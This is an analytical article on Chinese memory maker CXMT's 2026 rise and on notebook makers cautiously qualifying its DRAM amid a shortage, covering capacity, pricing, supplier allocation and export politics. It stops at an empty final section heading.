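HP sells the same notebook model in many configurations, which differ in memory, storage, keyboard and country of sale. Each configuration has its own product number and parts list, or bill of materials. For a common part such as memory, the list usually names several approved suppliers, and the factory uses whichever has stock.

A manufacturer keeps CXMT's chips out of the United States by approving them only on the parts lists for other markets. To prevent mistakes, workers or machines scan the label on each module or reel of chips before fitting it, and the production system rejects any part not on that order's list. Soldered memory needs more planning because the manufacturer has to make a separate version of the circuit board and keep it apart from the boards meant for American machines.

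The factory records each notebook's serial number together with the production lot of its memory. If a shipment goes to the wrong country or a lot turns out to be faulty, the company can find the affected machines without recalling every notebook. The company needs similar controls on spare parts, because a repair centre in the United States could otherwise fit a CXMT module in a machine that left the factory without one.

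HP may have planned such a split early on. In *HP Is Reportedly Left With Limited Choices*, Zuhair cited a Bank of America note suggesting that HP would limit CXMT's memory to models shipped in Asia and Europe. A Corsair memory module may show how companies label such products. Wccftech's *Chinese Memory Starts Entering Global Markets* described the module, which uses CXMT chips and has a product number ending in "-CN". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT enters the mainstream consumer memory* raised the possibility that Corsair sold it only in China, which would explain the suffix, but neither site confirmed this.

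Separate configurations cost money because the manufacturer has to hold more kinds of stock and can't send unsold notebooks from Europe to the United States if American demand picks up. The easiest solution is to use the chips only in models it doesn't sell in the United States. This would fit Nikkei's description of a small number of notebook models, though it would also fit a company being careful with a new part. After the first sale, the manufacturer no longer controls where a notebook goes, so a traveller or an online reseller can still bring one into the United States.

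### Why approval is worth having when purchases are small

A PC maker pays for qualification before it knows whether it will need the supplier. TechRadar compared the completed qualification to a switch that HP, Asus and Acer had built and could use later. The following example uses invented numbers to show when paying in advance makes financial sense.

Suppose testing CXMT's memory costs a PC maker $1 million. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that its usual suppliers will cut deliveries sharply for two quarters. If they do, CXMT could supply enough memory for 50,000 additional notebooks a quarter, and each notebook earns $60 after all other costs.

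- If the cut happens and the company has already approved the chips, it earns an extra $6 million (50,000 × 2 × $60).
- Before it knows whether the cut will happen, that prospect is worth $1.8 million (30% of $6 million), or $800,000 more than the cost of testing.
- If the company waits for the cut before it starts testing, it gains nothing, because the tests also take two quarters.

On these numbers, testing pays off if the chance of a cut is above about 17% ($1 million ÷ $6 million). The company would usually spend the $1 million and never need the chips, but testing would still have been sensible.

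Buying a small quantity lets a notebook maker find problems that laboratory tests miss, because thousands of customers use their notebooks in ways that engineers did not think to try. The rate of returns shows whether the memory is reliable. The factory also gets practice in handling the new part, and if the chips prove faulty, the damage is limited to a few models.

Approval might also help a PC maker negotiate with its existing suppliers, but probably not during a shortage, when those suppliers can sell everything they make. It would help more when memory is plentiful. MS Hwang, a research director at the market research firm Counterpoint, warned that China's presence could have an outsized effect in a future downturn, according to Taiwan News. TechRadar argued that the finished tests make it much cheaper for the brands to move larger orders to CXMT later. But that advantage fades as PC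 makers replace their models and CXMT changes its chips, because engineers then have to repeat some of the work.

An approved supplier is also of little use if it has no chips to sell. In the invented example, if CXMT could supply memory for only 10,000 notebooks a quarter instead of 50,000, the expected gain from testing would be $360,000, which is less than the tests would cost.

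## What CXMT could supply, and how far it eased the shortage

By a rough estimate, CXMT made enough DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 to put 16GB in every PC shipped worldwide. But it sold most of this to Chinese phone makers and cloud companies, and the notebooks in Nikkei's report probably used less than 1% of CXMT's output.

### Ownership, products and technology

The chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming founded CXMT in Hefei in 2016. Investors linked to the city's government own 36.8% of it, and a national chip investment fund is also a large shareholder, but CXMT stated in its prospectus that no single shareholder controls it. State-linked money helped because a DRAM maker must spend heavily for years before it can compete. CXMT became profitable only in 2025, when it earned 1.87 billion yuan on revenue of 61.8 billion, according to Quartr's *CXMT (688825) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Its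 rapid progress has led to allegations that former Samsung employees brought it stolen trade secrets.

CXMT is mainly a supplier of phone memory. According to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026), 66% of its 2025 revenue came from LPDDR, the family that includes LPDDR5X, and 32% came from DDR, which includes DDR5. A supply chain source told Yicai that CXMT's chips were in more than 30% of the Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's. CXMT therefore had experience supplying consumer devices in volume before foreign notebook makers approved its chips.

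CXMT has also begun moving to the next standard, LPDDR6. In its half-year report, the company said it was sending out samples and preparing for mass production, while Reuters reported that mass production had already begun for a Xiaomi phone. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, publicly congratulated CXMT on reaching mass production, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). CXMT has not disclosed how many of the chips work or how many it makes.

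CXMT is further behind in manufacturing than in product speeds. Each new generation of DRAM manufacturing shrinks the memory cell so that a wafer holds more bits. SK Hynix developed its LPDDR6 chip on the sixth generation of what the industry calls 10-nanometre-class DRAM. CXMT's newest process, G4, works at about 16 nanometres, which roughly corresponds to the third generation. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* also places the company "a few generations behind the leading edge." An older process can still produce a chip that meets the same speed standard, but CXMT gets fewer bits from each wafer.

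### Wafer capacity and market share

CXMT's monthly output grew sixfold, from 40,000 wafers in 2020 to 240,000 in 2025. The eighteenfold increase in the headline of TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) comes from comparing a monthly figure for 2020 with a quarterly one for 2025.

The table combines those figures with an estimate two sources gave Reuters (2025) and more recent Reuters figures that TrendForce relayed.

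| Date | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 40,000 |
| Mid-2025 | about 200,000 |
| End of 2025 | 240,000 |
| August 2026 | about 300,000 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 350,000–375,000 |
| After the planned new factories open | more than 600,000 |

The figure for the end of 2025 is uncertain. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) puts it at about 290,000 wafers. This may differ from the other estimate because one counts the wafers CXMT processed and the other counts how many its machines could have processed.

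The forecast for the end of 2026 comes from the research firm Citrini and would bring CXMT close to Micron, which TrendForce's report expects to reach 375,000 wafers. But Micron earns roughly twice as much from each wafer. According to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026), Counterpoint put world DRAM revenue at about $200 billion in the third quarter, with 21% going to Micron and 9% to CXMT, or about $42 billion and $18 billion. Micron fits more bits on a wafer and also sells HBM.

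Counterpoint's market shares come from 박 and Financial News (2026), both South Korean reports. They measure revenue, including revenue from HBM.

| Quarter | CXMT | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 4% | 33% | 39% | 22% |
| Q2 2026 | 10% | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| Q3 2026 | 9% | 38% | 29% | 21% |

CXMT's widely cited 10% share, which Counterpoint published in early September 2026, is for April to June. The share then slipped as SK Hynix's DRAM revenue grew by more than 40% in a quarter. Counterpoint thinks it could fall further as CXMT's rivals sell more HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

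CXMT's revenue share also rose partly because conventional DRAM, which is nearly all it sells, became much more expensive during the shortage. CXMT's share of revenue could therefore grow faster than its share of the world's memory chips.

### Profits and the share listing

CXMT's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 269.02 billion yuan, about $40 billion, and its net profit was 132.04 billion yuan. These figures come from the company's October 30 filing, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026). In the third quarter, CXMT earned 54.4 billion yuan, about 29 times its profit for all of 2025. It attributed the results to higher sales volumes, higher prices and lower unit costs.

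Most of the increase in CXMT's revenue came from higher prices. Third-quarter revenue was 7.1 times as high as a year earlier, while contract prices for conventional DRAM were roughly 4.0–4.6 times as high. If CXMT's prices followed the market, it sold about 55–80% more memory. Its wafer capacity had grown by about half over the same period, and improving yields could account for much of the remaining growth in volume.

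CXMT's July listing on Shanghai's Star Market, a board for technology companies, raised $8.6 billion, according to *CXMT plans second chip plant in Beijing*, a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The report called it the largest listing by a mainland Chinese chip company. CXMT had originally planned to raise half as much, to upgrade its production lines and fund research. Because of the proceeds and CXMT's profits, money is no longer the main limit on its growth.

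### Chipmaking machines and new factories

TechSpot reported that Citrini's researchers identified access to advanced chipmaking equipment as the main constraint on CXMT. The hardest machines to get are those for lithography, which prints circuit patterns on a wafer. The three large memory makers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest patterns, but export controls keep those machines out of China.

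CXMT relies on an older type of lithography, immersion DUV, which projects deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. Printing very fine lines this way takes several passes and therefore more machine time, so CXMT needs more lithography machines to process the same number of advanced wafers. According to *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* (Shilov, 2026), Citrini's forecast depends on CXMT getting enough of them.

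US export rules from October 2022 also restrict equipment for making DRAM in China, according to Reuters. *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026) reports that CXMT is responding by testing Chinese-made machines for its production lines. Chinese equipment could ease the constraint sooner in steps such as etching and cleaning than in lithography, where China's manufacturers are further behind.

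New factories also take time to build. CXMT began building its Beijing factory in 2020 and started production there in September 2023. It now has two factories in Hefei and one in Beijing, each with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Entrepreneur's *CXMT Weighs Second Beijing Fab After $8.6 Bn IPO*. On these figures, the three were already at about full capacity in August, so reaching 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year would require more machines in the existing buildings or early output from a new one.

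CXMT is building factories in Shanghai and Hefei and has discussed others, including a second one in Beijing, where talks were still at an early stage in August. According to TrendForce's summary, CXMT wants at least 60 million yuan ($8.9 million) in funding from the local development zone. The intended figure is probably 60 billion yuan, since the same summary puts the usual cost of an advanced DRAM factory at more than $10 billion.

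CXMT's long-term targets are much larger. Citrini thought it could reach 950,000 wafers a month by 2030, and Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, reported a goal of 30% of the market. Even if its rivals did not expand, 950,000 wafers would give CXMT only about 24% of market revenue at its present earnings per wafer. To reach 30%, it would also have to improve its process or sell more expensive products.

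### Chinese customers and HBM

CXMT has strong reasons to serve Chinese companies first. Its prospectus names Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance, Tencent, Lenovo, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo among its main customers, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026). Many of them bought its chips before the shortage, and if CXMT neglected them, it could lose them when memory became plentiful again.

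CXMT made only 3% of its 2025 revenue from sales outside mainland China and Hong Kong, Yicai reported, citing the company's prospectus. This understates how many of CXMT's chips leave China inside finished products. If a Chinese contract manufacturer buys the memory for an Acer notebook, for example, CXMT probably records a domestic sale.

Demand from AI data centres is growing in China too. In June CXMT signed a multi-year agreement worth more than 20 billion yuan ($2.94 billion) to supply Tencent with server DRAM, according to China Money Network's *China’s Cxmt Secures $3 Billion Memory Supply Deal with Tencent* (2026). *Can China’s memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving after IPO* (Liu, 2026) cites a source as saying that CXMT was also taking orders from ByteDance for server DDR5, after the customers had finished testing it. TrendForce expects server memory to become CXMT's largest business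 eventually. PC makers that turned to CXMT because servers had taken the output of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were therefore likely to compete with server buyers there too.

HBM could take still more of CXMT's wafers. Borecraft reported in May that CXMT was moving about 20% of its output, roughly 60,000 wafers a month, to HBM3. This is best treated as a plan at most, because progress has been slow. On October 30, *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼* (陳, 2026) reported that CXMT meant to start mass production of the newer HBM3E within two months but had only 20–30% of the capacity in place. In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

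US export controls leave Chinese AI companies few other sources of HBM. CXMT therefore has political as well as commercial reasons to keep working on HBM, even when ordinary DRAM is very profitable.

### Prices close to Samsung's

Other reporting supports the claim by Nikkei's source that CXMT was no cheaper than Samsung. A person familiar with Samsung told Yicai in July that some of CXMT's LPDDR chips were only a few per cent cheaper than equivalent SK Hynix products, and sometimes cost about the same. A merchant in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's large electronics market, said CXMT's products cost as much as Samsung's or more.

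CXMT's accounts also suggest that it was not selling memory at a deep discount. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 87.6% in the second quarter. TrendForce compared this with 84.9% at Micron and 83.2% at SK Hynix in their most recent quarters. CXMT uses an older process, so it would struggle to match those margins if its prices were much lower. The comparison is imperfect because the companies sell different mixes of products, and HBM costs more to make.

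CXMT had little reason to discount its memory, since it could sell everything it made at the market price. The Huaqiangbei merchant thought this pricing power came from the shortage and would be hard to keep if the large makers returned to consumer memory.

CXMT could afford to cut prices sharply in that case. Production costs took up only 10.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, leaving a gross margin of 89.5%. If it halved its prices and its costs stayed the same, the margin would still be 79%. This helps explain why Acer's Jason Chen could describe Chinese supply as disruptive to prices even though CXMT's chips were not cheap in August.

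### How far ahead buyers could book

In mid-July Lee reported that CXMT's shipments were booked through the end of 2027, while in early August Nikkei's sources said it was hard to secure supply beyond the current quarter. The two reports probably describe the same situation, though they seem to conflict. When established customers have reserved most of a supplier's output for the next 18 months, a new customer can buy only what is left, and the supplier may not know how much that is until shortly before delivery.

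Long-term agreements are now common in the memory industry. They limit price changes, commit the customer to a certain volume, and often require partial payment in advance. CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors in November that the company had signed such agreements with several major customers (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

Some chips can still become available at short notice, for example if yields improve or a customer orders less than planned. Phone makers may have freed some in 2026. TechRadar reported that Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had each cut their shipment targets more than once, and TrendForce noted that weak phone demand had led CXMT to make a smaller share of mobile memory. There is no direct evidence that HP, Asus or Acer put such chips in thin notebooks, but spare phone memory would explain how they could buy small quantities from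 a supplier with a full order book.

The reports on who made the bookings are harder to reconcile. Lee linked the rush of orders to PC brands, and Digital Citizen wrote that large manufacturers would probably get priority over smaller ones. But Nikkei's sources described PC makers as struggling to plan beyond September, which would be strange if HP had secured a firm supply until the end of 2027.

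The Nikkei and DIGITIMES reports may differ because the brands had placed orders that CXMT had not yet agreed to fill, or because the firm bookings belonged mainly to Lenovo, which was already a CXMT customer. Nikkei's report is probably the better guide to HP, Asus and Acer because its sources were discussing PC makers that had only just begun to use the chips. DIGITIMES's report is more useful as a description of total demand. Neither publication has published a contract or an allocation that would confirm either explanation.

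### Corsair, Gigabyte and other component makers

Companies that sell desktop PC parts adopted CXMT's memory more openly than notebook makers did. Only one of the two groups of parts companies buys memory chips in large quantities.

Corsair buys DRAM chips, has them mounted on modules, and sells the modules under its own name. TechSpot reported in July that Corsair and other memory brands were increasing their use of CXMT chips. These companies particularly need new suppliers because memory is their main product, so they have less to sell when they run short of chips.

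Customers usually buy the memory for Gigabyte's motherboards separately. Gigabyte's support for CXMT's chips helps module makers sell CXMT memory, but it does not mean that the company bought any.

CXMT's chips suit most desktop buyers, although TechSpot noted that the company could not yet make the high-end DDR5 that enthusiasts use for extreme overclocking (running memory far above its rated speed). Notebook makers need ordinary DDR5 rather than these high-end chips, so they compete with Corsair for the same limited supply.

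### How much memory the notebooks needed

The number of notebooks with CXMT's chips is undisclosed, so the following estimate assumes 300,000 in one quarter, each with 16GB. This assumption is probably generous.

Counterpoint put worldwide third-quarter revenue at about $200 billion and the average price at $1.90 per gigabit, which implies sales of about 105 billion gigabits, or about 13.2 billion gigabytes (GB). If CXMT received the average price, its 9% share of revenue represents about 1.2 billion GB.

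| | Memory in the quarter | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 13.2 billion GB | 100% |
| CXMT's output | 1.2 billion GB | 9% |
| 16GB for each of the 62.7 million PCs shipped | 1.0 billion GB | 7.6% |
| 16GB for 300,000 notebooks (assumed number) | 4.8 million GB | 0.04% |

The notebooks' memory would take up about 0.4% of CXMT's output, or roughly nine hours of production. At the average price, it would cost about $73 million. The Tencent agreement is worth about 40 times as much, though over several years. The notebooks' share of output would be even smaller if their true number were 30,000 or if each had only 8GB.

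The largest uncertainty in the table is CXMT's price per gigabit. CXMT sells almost no HBM, so its average price was probably below the world average and its output correspondingly higher. That would make the notebooks' share of its output even smaller. CXMT clearly made enough memory to supply many more notebooks, but other customers had already claimed most of it.

### Redirected chips and new capacity

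A notebook maker that buys from CXMT gets more memory, but its purchase doesn't necessarily add to the world's supply. If HP buys 4.8 million GB that CXMT would otherwise have sold to Xiaomi, HP can build 300,000 more notebooks, but Xiaomi has to buy the same amount from another supplier or make fewer phones.

New capacity, by contrast, adds to the total supply of chips. CXMT produces about 1,300GB per wafer (1.2 billion GB divided by 900,000 wafers in the quarter). If its capacity grows from 240,000 to 350,000 wafers a month during 2026, the additional wafers will produce about 430 million GB a quarter, or 3.3% of world output. If the starting capacity is 290,000, as Borecraft estimates, the increase is 1.8% of world output.

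CXMT's expansion added a useful amount of supply in a market where TrendForce forecast a gap between supply and demand of 1–2% in 2026. That forecast presumably already includes the expansion, which would have added only about half of its final amount on average over the year. Without the expansion, the gap might have been nearly twice as large. CXMT's growth therefore probably eased the shortage a little, but its sales to HP, Asus and Acer made almost no difference.

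PC makers can benefit from the expansion even when CXMT sells the new chips inside China. An AI server industry insider in Shenzhen told Yicai that their company used to buy memory from Micron but had greatly increased its purchases from CXMT in 2026. Micron can then sell the chips that company would have bought to other customers. But the three large memory makers may well offer such freed-up chips to other server companies first, so notebook makers will probably get only some of them.

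If CXMT switched 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, its supply of ordinary memory would fall further, by enough for nearly five million 16GB notebooks a month.

Growth in CXMT's sales volume may already have slowed. Its revenue rose 19% between the second and third quarters, while TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by 13–18%. If CXMT's prices rose by that much, it sold only about 1–5% more memory in the third quarter than in the second.

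## Why PC makers feared offending Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

An executive at one PC company told Nikkei, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment," TechRadar reported. The executive explained that three companies controlled more than 90% of the memory market, so a buyer had to stay low-key about using CXMT. In a South Korean summary of the same interview, *HP·ASUS, 노트북에 창신메모리 쓴다…"반도체 너무 부족해* (김, 2026), the executive said that suppliers had the upper hand, which made it hard for PC makers to expand their use of CXMT openly.

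PC makers feared that an offended supplier would deliver less memory. During a shortage, a supplier can easily do this, often without breaking a contract.

### How suppliers allocate scarce memory

A PC maker tells each supplier how much memory it expects to need, and the two sides usually negotiate a price for the coming quarter. When demand exceeds output, the supplier decides how much of each customer's request to fill, and this amount is called the customer's allocation.

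At an investor forum in August 2026, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the industry's traditional long-term agreements had lasted only 12 months and had not bound customers to buy. He called them handshake deals, according to *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026). Such loose agreements probably also gave customers little legal claim to the chips.

Micron has been replacing these deals with what it calls strategic customer agreements. It announced the first five-year agreement in March (Micron, 2026) and had signed 16 by its June results call. The table compares the two kinds of contract, using Mehrotra's August remarks and the transcript of the June call, *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (Micron, 2026).

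| | Traditional agreement | Micron's new agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | Usually five years, to the end of 2030; generally three for the car industry |
| Duty to buy | Not binding | The customer pays for the agreed volume even if it does not take the chips |
| Price | Renegotiated, often every quarter | Usually between a fixed floor and ceiling |
| Security | Little or none | $22 billion in deposits and other commitments across the 16 agreements |

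About $18 billion of the security is cash, which Micron will return mainly in the later years of the contracts. Customers who abandon their contracts forfeit the money, Fortune (2026) reported. In exchange for the security, Micron promises customers supply, and the largest agreements also cap the price of existing products at the market price of the second quarter of 2026.

The 16 agreements cover only about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume, and Micron did not name the customers on the call. 박 says Samsung and SK Hynix are also signing more long-term contracts. In August, Notebookcheck, citing DIGITIMES, reported that the three companies had finished negotiating sales of nearly all their 2027 output and often required deposits.

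Even a supplier that honours every contract can still make things harder for a customer. It can:

- refuse to sell more than the agreed volume
- offer a smaller allocation in the next round of talks
- deliver at the end of the agreed period instead of the beginning
- give other customers the scarcest types of chip
- ask for a higher price where the contract does not fix one
- provide samples of new products later than it gives them to competitors

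In 2026 a supplier that held back chips from a PC maker could sell them to someone else, whereas in a normal market it would have lost the sale. Micron's gross margin in the quarter to May was 87% in both its phone and PC business and its core data centre business, so moving chips from one to the other would have cost it very little.

TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (January 2026), citing Nikkei, reported that all three suppliers were asking buyers to disclose order volumes and end customers, with the stated aim of stopping hoarding. But a supplier that knows how many notebooks a company plans to build can also work out when the company must be buying some of its memory elsewhere.

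### The buyer's choice in numbers

Suppose a PC maker needs 100 units of memory a quarter but gets only 95 from the three large memory makers, so it buys 2 from CXMT. If the three then cut their deliveries by more than 2 units, or about 2.1%, the company ends up with less memory than if it had never bought from CXMT.

The company doesn't know whether a cut will come, so it has to weigh a certain gain of 2 units against a possible loss. The table shows how likely a cut would have to be for the expected loss to equal the gain.

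| Cut in deliveries | Units lost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 2 | 100% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 42% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 21% |
| 20% | 19 | 11% |
| 30% | 28.5 | 7% |

If the company thinks there is a 5% chance of a 10% cut, it expects to lose about 0.5 units and should buy from CXMT. If it thinks the chance is 30%, it expects to lose 2.85 units and should not buy from it.

These figures apply if all three suppliers react together and the cut lasts one quarter. If each supplies a third of the 95 units and only one reacts, that supplier would have to cut its deliveries by 6.3% to cancel the gain. A longer cut makes the purchase riskier. A 5% reduction by all three that lasts a year removes 19 units, so a one-off purchase of 2 units loses more than it gains on average if the chance of such a cut is above about 11%.

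The size of the purchase probably matters too, since a supplier is more likely to notice and resent a large one. If buying 2 units carried a 5% chance of a 20% cut (19 units), and buying 5 units carried a 30% chance of the same cut, the small purchase would gain the company about 1 unit on average (2 − 0.95). The large one would lose it 0.7 units on average (5 − 5.7), even though 5 units would have closed the whole gap. A company that believed these numbers would buy only a little from CXMT, which is consistent with the executive's phrase "too much".

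The probability is the weak point because the PC maker has to guess it, and an executive who has spent months pleading for chips may well overestimate it.

### Evidence of threats or punishment

There is no known evidence that Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron threatened a customer for buying from CXMT or cut its deliveries as punishment. The executive described a fear, and the published summaries of the Nikkei interview include no example of retaliation.

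The closest evidence concerns a different grievance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*, a mid-level employee at a memory maker told Nikkei that small brands were struggling to get attention, especially those that had "brutally cut prices and slashed orders" when the market was weak. "Relationships with memory suppliers matter in a crunch," the employee said. Micron's Mehrotra made a similar complaint in an interview reported by Wallstreetcn (2026), saying that "certain customers" had once pushed memory prices down to a third of their original level. Wallstreetcn took this as a reference to Apple.

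These remarks suggest that suppliers remember how customers treated them, and that at least one employee thinks that treatment affects who gets chips. They don't show that buying from a competitor has the same effect as cutting orders. A PC maker can buy memory from CXMT without cutting its orders from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron if it still takes everything they will sell it.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence against retaliation, because a punished customer might not know it. Micron shipped slightly more memory overall in the quarter to May, but its phone and PC business shipped less. A notebook maker whose deliveries shrank that spring could not have told whether Micron was punishing it or serving data centres first. A customer that suspected punishment would also have little to gain by complaining in public. Samsung declined to discuss customer relationships when Reuters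 (2025) asked about the shortage.

Some companies have used or sought CXMT's chips more openly. CXMT's prospectus names Lenovo as a main customer, and Corsair sells modules with CXMT chips. Apple's executives raised their plan to buy Chinese memory with President Trump and accused Micron of price gouging, according to Cult of Mac's *Micron fights to kill Apple’s Chinese memory chip plan*, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. None of the coverage of these companies mentions a supplier cutting them off. But Apple and Lenovo are very large customers, and Acer might reasonably expect suppliers to be less patient with it. Corsair is the better comparison because it is smaller and depends on memory for its main product.

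### Other explanations for the small volumes

HP, Asus and Acer had other reasons to buy little. The table shows which features of the August reports each explanation would account for.

| Explanation | Small purchases | Reticence | No US sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of offending the three large memory makers | Yes | Yes | No |
| CXMT had few chips to spare | Yes | No | No |
| CXMT was no cheaper | Partly | No | No |
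| Washington might object | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The shortage of CXMT chips could alone explain the low volumes. In July Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that China's memory makers were choosing their clients and dictating prices. CXMT was asking a higher price than even Huawei wanted to pay. A foreign notebook brand that had never been a customer was in a weak position to ask for more chips.

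The shortage explains purchases from CXMT better than price does. When Samsung has no more chips to sell, a PC maker has a reason to buy from CXMT even if it saves no money.

The evidence that US policy made PC makers cautious is stronger than TechRadar allowed when it wrote that the US government was not the main reason. Lee's supply chain sources linked July's rush of orders to signs that Washington was relaxing its stance. They also said the United States had briefly planned to put CXMT on the Entity List, its export blacklist, but had not announced it. The brands still depended on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as much as before, so if fear of those companies had been the main restraint, a political signal should not have had much effect.

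The rush is also hard to reconcile with an executive who, weeks later, dared not buy much. The executive may work for a more cautious company than the ones placing orders, or the brands may have wanted CXMT's chips badly enough to order them without wanting to be seen relying on them.

TechRadar called fear of the established suppliers "the binding constraint", meaning the one that determined how much CXMT memory PC makers bought. That goes further than the evidence. If CXMT offered less memory than PC makers were willing to risk buying, its supply would have limited their purchases instead. Tom's Hardware gave more weight to the Pentagon's listing of CXMT, and Semafor mentioned both restraints without ranking them.

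CXMT's limited supply most likely determined how much the PC makers bought from it in August, while fear of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron probably kept them quiet about the purchases and might have limited them later. That fear would matter more if CXMT had chips to spare during a shortage, and less once the three large memory makers needed the orders.

### What the three companies have said and done about CXMT

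Micron has been the most active of the three, and has focused on lobbying governments. Freifeld reported in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* (Reuters, April 2026) that the company was a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill that would tighten export controls on the machines Chinese companies use to make chips and press foreign toolmakers to follow the same rules. Micron's CEO, Sanjay Mehrotra, met members of key House and Senate committees. Toolmakers, which stood to lose sales, were lobbying for relief, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Urges Tighter U.S. Chip Equipment Curbs on China* (2026).

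A law restricting CXMT's access to advanced machines could hurt it far more than pressure on a few notebook makers would, because that access is the main limit on its growth. It would also let Micron avoid conflict with its own customers.

Micron's tone with investors was calmer. In June its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, acknowledged that CXMT and the Chinese flash memory maker YMTC had steadily improved and gained market share, but said the "overwhelming majority" of their output was still sold in China, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Acknowledges China’s Memory Progress While Noting Output Remains Largely Domestic* (2026). According to Cult of Mac's summary, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the following month that letting American companies buy Chinese memory could be disastrous. He compared it to what subsidised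 Chinese competition had done to American steel.

Micron's two messages are compatible if it sees CXMT as a small competitor now and a serious one later. Each also suited its audience, since investors wanted to hear that Micron's profits were safe and officials were more likely to act on a threat.

Samsung and SK Hynix have said much less in public about CXMT, and there is no sign that either has run a comparable campaign. Both have memory factories in China, which may be one reason for their caution. In June, South Korean industry sources told Digital Today that CXMT's entry into DDR5 for PCs was likely to affect the variety of supply more than price. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor at Sangmyung University, estimated that South Korea was two to three years ahead of China in general-purpose DRAM and more than five years ahead in HBM, according to a *Kyunghyang Shinmun* report cited by TrendForce.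 A lead of two or three years doesn't protect sales of ordinary notebook memory very well, because budget notebooks don't need chips made with the newest process.

### Trade-secret and patent disputes

Samsung's most serious grievance against CXMT is the alleged leak of its DRAM technology. South Korean authorities have accused ten former Samsung employees of passing CXMT secrets about Samsung's 10-nanometre-class DRAM process, which Samsung had spent five years and more than $1 billion developing. CXMT allegedly recruited the employees and later made one of them its head of development. The secrets would have saved CXMT much of the time and cost of working out the process itself.

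In February 2026 Tom's Hardware still described the theft as an allegation. The defendants are individuals, so a conviction would not by itself stop CXMT from selling memory or HP from buying it.

A civil case could affect buyers more directly. If Samsung or another company persuaded a court or trade tribunal that CXMT's chips used stolen secrets or infringed its patents, it could ask for an order blocking imports of the chips and perhaps of the notebooks that contain them. Accounts of how the three memory makers responded to CXMT in 2026 mention no such lawsuit. The memory makers would have reason to wait, because CXMT sells mostly in China, where a foreign company might find it hard to win, and a case elsewhere would be more worthwhile once CXMT had substantial exports.

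A court could block CXMT's chips, which gives PC makers another reason to keep purchases small. A brand can replace the chips if they are in only a few models, but not quickly if it has soldered them into half its range.

### Whether an approved rival weakens the three companies

For now, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can easily ignore the notebooks. Even on a generous estimate, the CXMT memory in them was worth about $73 million. Micron alone took in $54.2 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), so the purchase would equal about 0.13% of its revenue for that quarter. Micron had a gross margin of 87% and expected supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028.

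TechRadar argued that the long-term outlook is worse for the three memory makers, because customers weaken an oligopoly when they become willing to approve an alternative. American senators who oppose Chinese memory made a similar point about Apple in a July letter, warning that once the company used the chips in one market, extending them worldwide would be "a single procurement decision away" (Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, 2026).

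An approved rival supplier can bring prices down even if it sells nothing. Suppose memory has become plentiful and a PC maker buys 100 units from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron at $10 each, for a total of $1,000. CXMT then offers it 20 units at $9 each. If the three keep their price, they lose those 20 units and collect $800, but if they match CXMT's price on the whole order, they collect $900. They would therefore match it, and the PC maker would save $100 without buying anything from CXMT. If the PC maker had not already tested CXMT's memory, the three could have ignored the offer for the two quarters that testing takes.

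Investors seem to take the threat seriously, at least from large buyers. On August 24, 2026, Micron's shares fell 5.5% in the first five minutes of trading after a report that the Trump administration would let Apple buy Chinese memory, according to The Motley Fool's *Why Micron Stock Dropped This Morning* (2026). A five-minute fall is a crude measure of investors' concern, and Apple buys far more memory than Acer.

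Micron's new contracts give it some protection against losing customers to CXMT. Customers must pay for the memory they have agreed to buy even if CXMT later offers the same memory for less, so switching would mean paying twice. The contracts' floor prices also keep Micron's gross margin on those sales above its previous record, which an analyst on the June call put at about 62%. The contracts can keep customers from moving to CXMT until 2030 without anyone having to threaten them. But Micron expects them to cover only about half of its revenue, or somewhat more, once it has signed all the agreements it plans, so CXMT could still compete for the rest.

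## What US law forbids, and why the notebooks were sold elsewhere

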